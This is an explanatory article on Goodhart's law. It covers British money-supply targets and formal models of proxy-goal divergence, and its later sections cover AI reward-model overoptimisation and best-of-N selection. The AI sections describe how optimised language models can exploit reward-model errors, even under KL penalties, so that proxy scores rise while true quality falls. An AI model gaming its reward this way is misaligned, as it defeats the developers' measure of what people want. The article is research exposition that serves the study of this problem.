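# Goodhart's law and proxy metrics: how a single index comes to be optimised or ignored

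## What Goodhart's law says and where it came from

Goodhart's law is the proposition that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measures once people or machines come under pressure to improve it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote down a version of it in 1975 while working on monetary policy. Writers on education, policing, science and artificial intelligence have since adopted it. The University of Bonn (2023) gives a simple example from colonial Hanoi, where the French government wanted fewer rats and paid residents for every rat tail they handed in. People soon noticed rats without tails running through the city. The catchers had presumably released them to breed and supply more tails, and a few residents set up rat farms. The number of tails handed in could therefore rise without any fall in the number of rats.

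The *goal* (G in formulas) is what the government cared about, a city with fewer rats. Goals are usually hard to observe directly. A *proxy* (M in formulas) is an observable quantity used in place of the goal, as the tails were. A proxy becomes a *target* when people are rewarded or punished for its value, as happened once the tails earned money. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or machines select or act for a high value of the proxy; a bigger bounty would have increased it. The *Goodhart effect* is the weakening or reversal of the link between M and G that this pressure causes. *Gaming* is raising the proxy by means that do not serve the goal, as the rat farmers did. An *index* is one published number or grade that sums up several things, such as a hospital rating that combines waiting times with death rates.

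### The monetary problem

In the early 1970s Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, and the goal in question was low inflation. Central banks cannot set inflation directly. They can influence how fast the stock of money grows, and the hope was that money growth would govern spending. The reasoning runs through velocity, the number of times a year that the average pound turns into somebody's income. Write M for the money stock (which is also the proxy here), Y for total income at current prices and V for velocity, so that MV = Y. Then, roughly:

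growth of Y = growth of M + growth of V

If V is steady, or economists can predict its movements from interest rates, a government that restrains M will also restrain Y and prices. If V changes unpredictably, controlling M achieves very little.

The evidence at first looked encouraging. In 1968 the Bank set up a group of economists to test the idea, as Needham describes in *The 1981 Budget*. The group found British velocity "fairly stable" in its final report in 1970, of which Goodhart was the principal author. In 1971 the authorities acted on this finding by abolishing the ceilings on bank lending that had been in force for most of the 1960s and undertaking to control money through interest rates instead. In March 1972 officials set an unpublished target, taken from the Bank's equations, of 20% growth in M3 over the financial year. M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing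 deposits, grew by 27%. For the following year they wanted growth of no more than 15%, but M3 grew by 25%.

Part of the trouble was a lack of will, since the prime minister, Edward Heath, was more committed to his target for economic growth than to an unpublished one for M3, as Needham points out, and he resisted higher interest rates. But the equation had failed too. Banks, no longer subject to ceilings, competed for large deposits by paying high interest, and for a while some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back in a bank. Such deposits increased M3 without financing any spending. M1, the narrow measure (cash plus deposits that customers can withdraw on demand), excluded them and kept its statistical link with incomes through the decade. Monetarists, who held that money growth determines inflation, drew a different lesson, because the highest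 inflation in British history had followed the surge in M3.

Goodhart told a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the conference paper, calls the experience since 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Relationships between money and income had broken down in many countries by 1975, and some deterioration was to be expected after an oil shock and a property bust. But Goodhart had observed that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money each central bank had chosen as its target.

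The fit of the chosen measures would probably have worsened more than that of the others even if no central bank had used them to guide policy, because each bank had picked the measure with the best past fit, and a best past fit is partly luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, count this kind of selection as one of four mechanisms covered by the name.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives an everyday example that involves neither cheating nor luck. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. But a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depends on customs and institutions that the policy would disturb.

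### Targets and outcomes, 1976 to 1987

Britain published its first monetary target in July 1976, under a Labour government and after the regularity had already collapsed. These dates do not quite fit popular accounts, which often present the money-supply targets of Margaret Thatcher's government as the case that proved Goodhart right. Hotson (2010), a former junior economist at the Bank, insists in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that the policy rested on "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies" and never on a stable equation. In a 1975 memo that Needham quotes, one Bank director hoped that a public target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck".

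The targets from December 1976 were for sterling M3 (£M3), which was cash held by the public plus the sterling deposits of UK residents. Bernanke and Mishkin compare each target with its outcome in *Central Bank Behavior and the Strategy of Monetary Policy* (1992).

| Period | Target growth of £M3 (%) | Outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April 1976 to April 1977 | 9–13 | 8.0 |
| April 1977 to April 1978 | 9–13 | 15.1 |
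| April 1978 to April 1979 | 8–12 | 11.4 |
| October 1978 to October 1979 | 8–12 | 13.7 |
| June 1979 to October 1980 | 7–11 | 17.2 |
| February 1980 to April 1981 | 7–11 | 19.4 |
| February 1981 to April 1982 | 6–10 | 12.8 |
| February 1982 to April 1983 | 8–12 | 11.2 |
| February 1983 to April 1984 | 7–11 | 9.5 |
| February 1984 to April 1985 | 6–10 | 11.9 |
| March 1985 to March 1986 | 5–9 (suspended October 1985) | 16.7 |
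| March 1986 to March 1987 | 11–15 (suspended October 1986) | 19.0 |

Money growth overshot the range in eight of the twelve periods. The government hit its range in 1983–84, with growth of 9.5%, because it had moved the range up. In March 1980 the Chancellor, Sir Geoffrey Howe, had promised to bring growth down to around 6% by 1983–84, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament.

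The Goodhart effect is easiest to see in a scheme that the Bank introduced in December 1973 and its staff nicknamed the corset. It penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by moving business into forms that did not count as deposits, so recorded money growth slowed more than credit growth did. Bernanke and Mishkin remark that elementary economics would predict this, because a tax on one component of a measure distorts the relation between the measure and everything else. When the government removed the corset in 1980, the business moved back into deposits. Bank staff had forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2% that month, but it rose by nearly 5%.

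This doesn't explain all of the overshoot. The end of exchange controls and faster financial innovation also pushed £M3 up, and would have loosened its link with spending even if nobody had made it a target. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* reported in 1981 that the narrower measures of money had grown much more slowly.

In December 1980, according to Hansard, Howe told the House of Commons that the underlying growth of £M3 was probably about 20% a year. An MP, Mr Knox, asked him to confirm that he did not expect similar inflation 18 to 30 months later, and asked whether this cast some doubt on monetarism. Inflation had peaked at 21.9% in May 1980 and fell to 12.6% by March 1981, amid a deep recession. It stayed well below the level of the 1970s for the rest of the decade. Britain therefore moved closer to its goal of lower inflation while the money supply figure looked terrible,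 the reverse of the Hanoi case, where the number could improve as the goal got further away. Goodhart's sentence covers both cases because it concerns a link that breaks and leaves open which side moves.

Ministers began to give £M3 less weight. They cut interest rates by one point in July 1980 and by two more in November, even though £M3 was still overshooting its target. Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told Parliament in February 1981 that no single measure could fully capture monetary conditions, according to Hansard. By 1982 the government had one target range for three measures of money, as Fforde explained to an American audience that May in *Setting monetary objectives*. It dropped the £M3 target in 1987.

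Only the target for M0, the monetary base, which is mostly notes and coin, survived. The government added a target range for it in 1984, and by Bernanke and Mishkin's figures M0 finished inside its range in five of the seven periods to 1991. It also kept some of its value as a measure. M0 grew quickly while the authorities were holding down the pound in 1987–88, and inflation then rose. Hotson recalls that the most robust money equation at the Bank in his day related banknotes to consumer spending, and that the statisticians used it to plan the printing plant's work. M0 may have lasted because cash tracks spending or because policy relied on it less heavily than on £M3, but the figures alone don't show which.

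### From a forecast to a maxim

Most people know the law in the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her subject in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) was the audit of British universities, and she drew on Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had put the point in nearly the same terms a year earlier.

Strathern's version changes Goodhart's claim more than it appears to. Goodhart forecast how a relation between two quantities would "tend to" behave, which anyone with data can test by estimating the relation before and after a policy begins. Strathern's sentence drops the hedge and judges the quality of a single measure. Her wording implies that M0 should have stopped being a good measure when it became a target, whereas Goodhart's implies only that it was at risk. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers,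 moves further from the original by defining the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, without mentioning a target.

Strathern observed that the more an upper second-class degree becomes the expected result, the less it helps anyone tell students apart. This can happen without any gaming, since students may have worked harder and learned more to meet the target. A proxy can therefore succeed as an incentive while failing as a source of information, and the phrase "ceases to be a good measure" does not distinguish that outcome from fraud.

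The broad wording also applies readily to machines, since engineers judge them by numbers too. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. A *reward* is a number that a training procedure assigns to a system's behaviour as a stand-in for how good it was. *Reinforcement learning* is a training method that adjusts a system over many trials so that behaviour with a higher reward becomes more likely. Benchmark scores and rewards are both proxies, and reinforcement learning applies optimisation pressure very directly.

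### Campbell, Lucas and Ravetz

Others had similar ideas at about the same time. The closest is Campbell's law, named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's sentence does not mention this distortion. Campbell's evidence, which he called "predominantly anecdotal", included police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Some officers corrupted the statistic by leaving complaints unrecorded. The pressure also distorted justice, because burglars could earn lighter sentences by confessing to extra unsolved burglaries, including, one sociologist believed, some they had not committed.

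Campbell also compared Chicago's elections with its census. The elections had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the votes. He explained that jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

The Lucas critique, published by the American economist Robert Lucas in 1976, gives a reason for the breakdown. People adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so a relationship that economists estimate under one policy cannot reliably predict the results of another. Steele considers Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two, because forecasters can respond to Lucas's critique by building the likely reactions of rational people into their models. Goodhart thinks his own law is "rather more general". A government that has announced a target wants to be seen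 to meet it, and may change its own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the figure. The upward revision of the £M3 range seems to be an example.

Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, had discussed gaming in a 1971 book on the social problems of science. He focused on tasks with complex or subtle aims, where skilled people can meet the formal requirements while pursuing their own ends. He did not formulate a law, but he did recognise that gaming is easy when outsiders cannot readily tell good work from bad.

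Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* notes that Goodhart's sentence appears to be older than the Lucas critique. His claim to priority over Campbell is weaker. Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell came first, because versions of Campbell's law date back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that order and adds that the two men noticed the problem independently. Rodamar seems right about the dates. If the law means Strathern's maxim about evaluation, Campbell also has the better claim to its content, because he, unlike Goodhart, was writing about evaluation.

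### Optimised or ignored

All of these formulations concern a number that somebody acts on, but a number can also fail because nobody acts on it. An index is *optimised* when people or machines push it in the desired direction and the goal does not follow. It is *ignored* when it moves and nobody responds, a danger for warnings such as the Doomsday Clock, on which a panel of experts marks how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. Goodhart's law as stated covers only the first failure. It gives no reason to expect an index's link with the goal to weaken when there is no pressure on the index, as with Campbell's trusted census.

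British monetary policy provides examples of an index being distorted and of one being ignored. The corset distorted £M3 because the authorities were trying to control it, while in 1972 Heath let M3 grow unchecked because he cared more about something else. Distortion can also lead to neglect, since ministers have good reason to stop following a number that has lost its meaning, as they did in 1980. The remedies for the two problems conflict, because the obvious way to stop people ignoring an index is to attach consequences to it, which makes it a target and exposes it to distortion.

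## Formal models of how a proxy comes apart from its goal

In stating his law, Goodhart predicted that a regularity would tend to collapse under pressure but did not explain how. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts cases where M exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to increase optimisation pressure.

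### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for luck. The model is

M = G + error

where the error follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A company that interviews 200 people and hires the one who interviews best has probably found somebody able who also had a good day. The new employee will tend to do worse than the interview suggested, although nobody cheated and the interview was worth holding.

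The size of the disappointment is easy to work out in a simple case. Let the goal and the error be independent, meaning that neither helps to predict the other, and give each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The two quantities then have identical distributions and contribute to M in the same way, so if M is 4, the best estimate is that each contributed 2. More generally,

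expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

and with an error variance of 3, the same reading of 4 would imply an expected goal value of only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure avoids it. It is also the mildest. In the example the expected goal still rises by half a unit for every unit of M, so the company should still hire the top scorer. A second round of interviews with a different panel would reveal the effect. The top scorers would drop back towards the average, and the bottom scorers would improve.

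In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary used cars, low mileage is a sign of good condition. But a twenty-year-old car with almost no miles on it has probably stood unused for years, which is bad for the seals and the tyres. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In "model insufficiency" the regulator has fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to a curve that happens to be nearly straight over the observed range. In a "change in regime" the relationship itself is different beyond some point a:

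G = M + x if M ≤ a
G = M + y if M > a

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so the same reading goes with more damage than earlier data would suggest. Collecting more ordinary cases would not reveal either problem. The regulator has to compare M with G among the extreme cases alone. The regressional model predicts that the same straight line continues there.

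*Causal* Goodhart requires the regulator to change the cases, not just choose among them. Suppose a parent judges a child's health by a thermometer. Infection raises the child's temperature, and so the reading. Paracetamol lowers both without curing the infection. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention because it acts on a variable that lies between the goal and the proxy. Holding the thermometer under a cold tap would be metric manipulation, which changes only the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe intervention on a shared cause, such as general test-taking skills that make scores on two tests correlate. A teacher who trains those skills may raise both scores. Once every pupil has the skills, however, they no longer explain the differences between pupils, and a score on one test becomes a poorer guide to the score on the other.

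The regulator can detect a causal effect by comparing cases where the proxy was already good with cases where somebody made it good. For example, a normal temperature is decent evidence of health in a child who has had no medicine, but much weaker evidence an hour after paracetamol.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody with a different goal takes advantage of the regulator's choice of proxy. The version that Manheim and Garrabrant associate with Campbell's law can work without anyone altering a case. The regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is the error, and the other party, whose goal is G_A, selects on M_A = G_A × X. Suppose a city awards a contract to the bid with the highest score, which is the bid's quality plus its polish, and an official who wants friends to win draws up the shortlist. If G_A is positive for friends and negative for rivals, and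 X is positive for polished bids and negative for shabby ones, then G_A × X is high for friends with polished bids and rivals with shabby ones. The official shortlists those bids. The city then picks a polished bid, which comes from a friend, even if friends' bids were no more polished than anyone else's before the shortlist was drawn up.

The *cobra effect* is named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed snakes, a history Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". In their model, an incentive adds the regulator's metric, M_R, to whatever the agent already wanted, and the agent then finds a cause of M_R that the regulator had not noticed or had assumed to be constant. In Hanoi, that cause was rat farming. The agent may also only select, as when a head teacher whose pay depends on average exam results enters only the strongest pupils. If the effect is adversarial,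 the link between metric and goal should weaken after agents learn the rule, and most where they have most to gain, while a second measure they do not know about should keep working.

The mechanisms often occur together. Banks produced an adversarial effect by moving business out of deposits to avoid the corset, and targeting whichever measure of money had fitted best in the past added a regressional effect.

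### When more selection does harm

A regulator who faces only the regressional mechanism, with normal errors, never loses by raising the threshold. Changing only the shape of the error distribution can change this. Suppose the goal is still normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, but the error is +10 in a random 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. The correlation between proxy and goal, which measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.71 in both examples, so a regulator who looked only at the correlation could not tell them apart.

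| Accept cases with proxy above | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, rare +10 error | Share of accepted cases with the +10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.43 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 31% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.39 | 88% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 6.08 | 2.37 | over 99.9% |

At low thresholds, the proxy with the rare error is better because it is exactly right 99% of the time. But 1 in every 100 cases is a fluke, and flukes nearly always pass. Out of the same 100, about 2.3 other cases exceed a threshold of 2, but only about 0.13 exceed a threshold of 3. Most cases accepted at 3 are therefore flukes, and their goal values average 0 because the error occurs at random. The best threshold is about 1.7, which accepts roughly the top 5% of cases and gives an average goal of 1.72.

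Above a threshold of 10, the average recovers because a case with a +10 error now also needs a high goal value to pass. At a threshold of 12, the regulator gets a better average than at any lower threshold, but only about one case in 4,400 passes.

### Thin and heavy tails

The outcome depends on how much a higher goal value improves a case's chance of passing. A case with G = 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller than a case with G = 0 needs. How much that helps depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The next table shows how many times more likely the case with G = 1 is to pass, for three kinds of error. The normal error has variance 1. The exponential error has mean 1, and the chance of exceeding a threshold falls by the same factor with each unit added to the threshold. For the power law, the chance of an error above x is 1/x³.

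| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, a stricter threshold increases how many times likelier a case with a better goal value is to pass than one with a worse value. With exponential errors this ratio stays constant, so extra selection achieves nothing. With power-law errors it shrinks towards 1, so cases eventually pass for reasons that have almost nothing to do with the goal. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain the difference by what usually makes up a very high total of goal and error. If both are normal, it is a moderately large amount of each. If both have heavy tails, it is usually an extremely large value of one and an ordinary value of the other.

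*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between proxy and goal among cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. When the proxy is the goal plus an error, and goal and error are both normally distributed, this correlation falls towards 0 as the threshold rises, but extremely slowly. In an example where goal and error have equal variances, it is 0.71 across all cases, 0.31 among those above a threshold of 3 and 0.23 among those above 5. The average goal value among the selected cases still rises with the threshold.

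They then took a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average goal climbs to a plateau of

e^λ / (e^λ − 1) − 1/λ

where 1/λ is the average error. An average error of 0.1 gives a plateau of 0.90, and an average error of 0.5 gives 0.66, compared with 0.5 for no selection at all. With power-law errors, the average goal rises, peaks, and then falls back to 0.5. Along the way the correlation among accepted cases turns negative. This happens because large power-law errors tend to overshoot the threshold by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the size of the error required. A case with a low goal value needs a bigger error to pass, so when it does pass it tends to finish further up the list.

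A heavy tail in the goal does no harm. When both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among accepted cases approaches 1 as selection tightens, so the proxy becomes more reliable. When the error has a much heavier tail, selection eventually backfires, but this may happen only when selection is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm appeared only when the regulator accepted about one case in four million. They also tried log-normal errors, which they could study only numerically, and the average value of the goal seemed to rise, fall and then rise again, as it does in the +10 example.

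They draw a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed results. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, accepting a smaller share of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would mean accepting at least about half of the cases, and a regulator who wanted only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious. It would forbid almost any selection in the +10 example, although selection there helps until only 5% of cases remain, and no limit is necessary with normally distributed errors.

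*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended these results to any goal with an upper and a lower bound, as long as the error is independent of the goal. It studied *best-of-N selection*, in which an AI system produces N answers, a second model (the *reward model*) scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A larger N corresponds to a higher threshold. As N grows, the goal value of the returned answer approaches the best possible value if errors are normal, reaches a plateau if they follow a Laplace distribution (which has exponential tails), and falls back to that of an average answer if they are heavy-tailed. A higher correlation between score and goal does not change which of these happens, but with heavy-tailed errors it raises the N at which the goal value starts to fall.

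### "Catastrophic Goodhart"

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give more general conditions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than the goal's, then the average goal among accepted cases returns to the average among all cases as the threshold rises without limit. If the independent error instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, and the goal has no upper bound, the average goal among accepted cases rises without limit. An error with a maximum counts as light-tailed, which is why the +10 example recovers at high thresholds. The theorem covers only the limit, so a regulator working at a threshold of 5 in that example could not rely on this recovery.

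The paper mainly examines a safeguard used in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where developers train a reward model to predict human ratings and then train a language model to score well on it. The safeguard, which developers usually include, is a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original's. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original cannot exploit the reward model's errors very much.

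Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can exploit them heavily with almost no KL divergence. Under the power law from the table above, shifting one output in a thousand to outputs whose error exceeds 1,000 raises the average reward by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Shifting one output in a million to errors above a million raises the reward by as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003. With normal errors, the first shift would require a divergence of about 500. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the training process. They add that a bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent the problem, but could misstate the goal where rare huge gains and losses matter, as in stock trading.

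A reader of Thomas and Kwa's original post objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that "being as bad as if you hadn't optimized at all isn't very bad". The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while it learns another. In their model, when goal and error are independent, a higher goal value can never reduce a case's chance of passing. Selection may therefore be useless on average, but it cannot leave the regulator worse off than a random choice would.

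### Errors that depend on the goal

This floor disappears if the size of the error is related to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study such cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and name the possible outcomes, defining each by what happens as the threshold rises without limit.

| Outcome | Average goal among accepted cases | Correlation of proxy and goal among accepted cases |
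|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | approaches its maximum | stays positive |
| Benign | approaches its maximum | falls to 0 |
| Weak | stays below some level short of its maximum | not part of the definition |
| Strong | approaches its minimum | not part of the definition |

The terminology differs from paper to paper. Under heavy-tailed error, the goal can fall back to its average over all cases. This result is "strong" in the 2024 paper by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who used the term for a negative correlation among accepted cases, but it is "weak" by the 2025 definitions and "catastrophic" to Kwa and colleagues. The 2025 definitions also concern only the limit. They classify the +10 example as "no Goodhart" because, at extreme thresholds, almost every accepted case has the same +10 error and the proxy ranks them perfectly, even though a regulator who stopped at a threshold of 5 would have lost everything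 that selection had gained.

When goal and error are jointly normal, dropping independence changes surprisingly little. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for that of the error and c for their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for high thresholds m

average G ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the half unit of goal per unit of proxy found earlier. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The formula needs only a + c to be positive, which is true exactly when the proxy and goal are positively correlated. So if the two are jointly normal and positively correlated, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stronger.

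The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where low goal values go with large errors. The average goal then falls to 0, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now a number that is larger for lighter tails. Lighter tails therefore make the average goal fall faster, the reverse of the result for independent errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the average goal falls without limit, even though the error has a mean of 0 and the same variance at every value of the goal. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest where the goal is lowest, so a regulator who checked the proxy for bias and noise at every level of the goal would find nothing wrong.

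Heavy tails are not even necessary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems with right and wrong answers, where the scores of both kinds follow normal distributions. Right answers score higher on average, by a margin d, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, by s standard deviations' worth of points (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). With few answers to choose from, the higher average wins. With many, the top score comes from whichever group is more spread out, and accuracy tends to 0. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

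n = exp(d² / 2s²)

When d is 1, this is about 7 answers if s is 0.5 and about 3,000 if s is 0.25. A small error in estimating the spread therefore greatly changes when selection should stop.

Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for goals with many possible values. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on the goal's value, extreme selection favours the goal value with the largest spread, however bad that value is. In their simulations, the largest decline left the selected results worse than random choice, and extra selection did harm even in a set-up where the proxy's rank accuracy was 0.83.

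A counterexample in a footnote by Kwa and colleagues shows how odd this can get. Start with a standard normal goal and an independent normal error of variance 4, for which more selection always helps. Now remove the error entirely for every case whose goal lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The proxy has become more accurate, yet the average goal no longer rises without limit, because only cases in the noisy middle can reach extreme scores. (The footnote puts the limit at 0. It should be 1, because within the noisy range the cases with the highest goal values still pass most easily, and increasingly so as the threshold rises.)

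El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a more realistic source of dependence. A recommendation algorithm suggests content, the user asks for more or less of something, and the user's stated taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any version was 56,539.

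Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, drop the equation M = G + error. In their model, an agent knows its environment and chooses whatever leads to the outcomes that a fixed proxy ranks highest. They compare a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, with a highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary objective and would rearrange the world to suit it. They assume that almost all the outcomes the second robot might aim for are worth far less than the present state of the world. Under conditions they specify, a proxy leads to results nearly this bad unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

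This is the limiting case of extremal Goodhart. It answers the complaint that "no better than average" is not very bad, because an arbitrary outcome is quite different from what happens when the agent does nothing. The argument assumes that the agent can reach outcomes far from anything familiar and that nobody corrects its objective along the way.

### What becomes of the slogan

Strathern's maxim, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target, is false in several of these models. When errors are independent and thin-tailed, or jointly normal, the goal keeps improving however hard a regulator selects on the proxy. The same holds if the goal has a heavier tail than an independent error. In the jointly normal case, however, the regulator loses the ability to tell the accepted cases apart. Goodhart's "tend to" fits the models better than Strathern's flat statement, since in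 most of them the correlation between proxy and goal weakens somewhat among the accepted cases.

There is also a guarantee that makes no assumption about tails or independence. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bounds the loss in terms of two numbers, the correlation r between proxy and goal under some starting behaviour, and the chi-squared divergence χ², which measures how far the new behaviour departs from it. In units of standard deviations,

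gain in G ≥ (gain in M − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

The guarantee holds because any gain in M consists of a part that follows G and a part unrelated to it, and χ² limits how far the unrelated part can move. For a regulator who accepts the top tenth of cases, χ² is 9, and the gain in M is about 1.75 if M is roughly normal. The goal must then improve by at least about 1.3 if the correlation is 0.99, but the formula guarantees nothing if the correlation is 0.71. According to a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the new behaviour also cannot make any outcome exponentially more likely than it was before, so the guarantee is mainly useful when the starting behaviour is already competent.

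The maxim is more accurate when people change their behaviour in response to a target. Most of these models treat targeting as a choice among existing cases, whose goals and errors don't change, but a bounty on rat tails creates new cases. Such responses fall under the causal and adversarial mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant only sketch. Economists have a separate theory of how workers divide their effort between tasks that count toward a measure and tasks that don't.

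### Why the conditions are hard to check

To tell which model applies, a regulator needs to know how the goal and the error behave together in the most extreme cases. The error is M − G, so measuring it requires measuring the goal, but the regulator uses a proxy because the goal is hard to observe. Even with perfect measurements, rare errors are easy to miss. In the +10 example, a regulator who audits 100 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of finding no fluke, and would then conclude that the proxy and the goal are identical.

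Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of scores, so we can't establish from a sample what happens when N is larger than the sample size. In one of their simulations, the error had a tail so slightly heavy that the average goal value was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the sample size.

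Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models, using 30,000 random strings of text in one test and 16,000 passages written by a language model in another. Most of the scores looked close to normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text with very high scores and found little to exploit. But there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, too many to search exhaustively. They could also observe only the tail of the proxy, which suggests that the error is light-tailed but does not prove it. Other researchers have measured goals falling as reward scores rise, which could not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the goal.

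Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from this uncertainty in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. They regard the harmful regime as a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves out many things and the error can grow along any of them. They therefore want a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Not knowing how heavy the tail is gives good reason for caution, but it does not show that the tail is heavy, and setting the limit requires the same missing information. Gui and colleagues examined real answers scored by learned reward models, with up to 32 answers per question, and found few failures of this kind, all in code generation.

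## Controlled experiments with optimisers and with people

When a goal can't be observed, researchers can run an experiment in which they choose the goal themselves. They can then measure the proxy's error exactly, even in extreme cases, and increase the optimisation pressure while holding everything else fixed, which is rarely possible with field data such as the record of £M3.

### A judge in place of people

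Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, carried out the founding experiment on language models. Developers normally train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model and defined its score as the goal. It had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, at far less cost than human labellers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model (the *policy*) against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

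The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimised one, and set the original policy's gold score to 0. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gains and β the later losses. The first curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. So if the gold score peaked when the system chose the best of 32 answers, the formula implies that choosing the best of about 60,000 would be no better than taking the first answer that came. The reinforcement learning curve comes down more slowly, and reaches 0 at about 7.4 times the divergence of its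 peak.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

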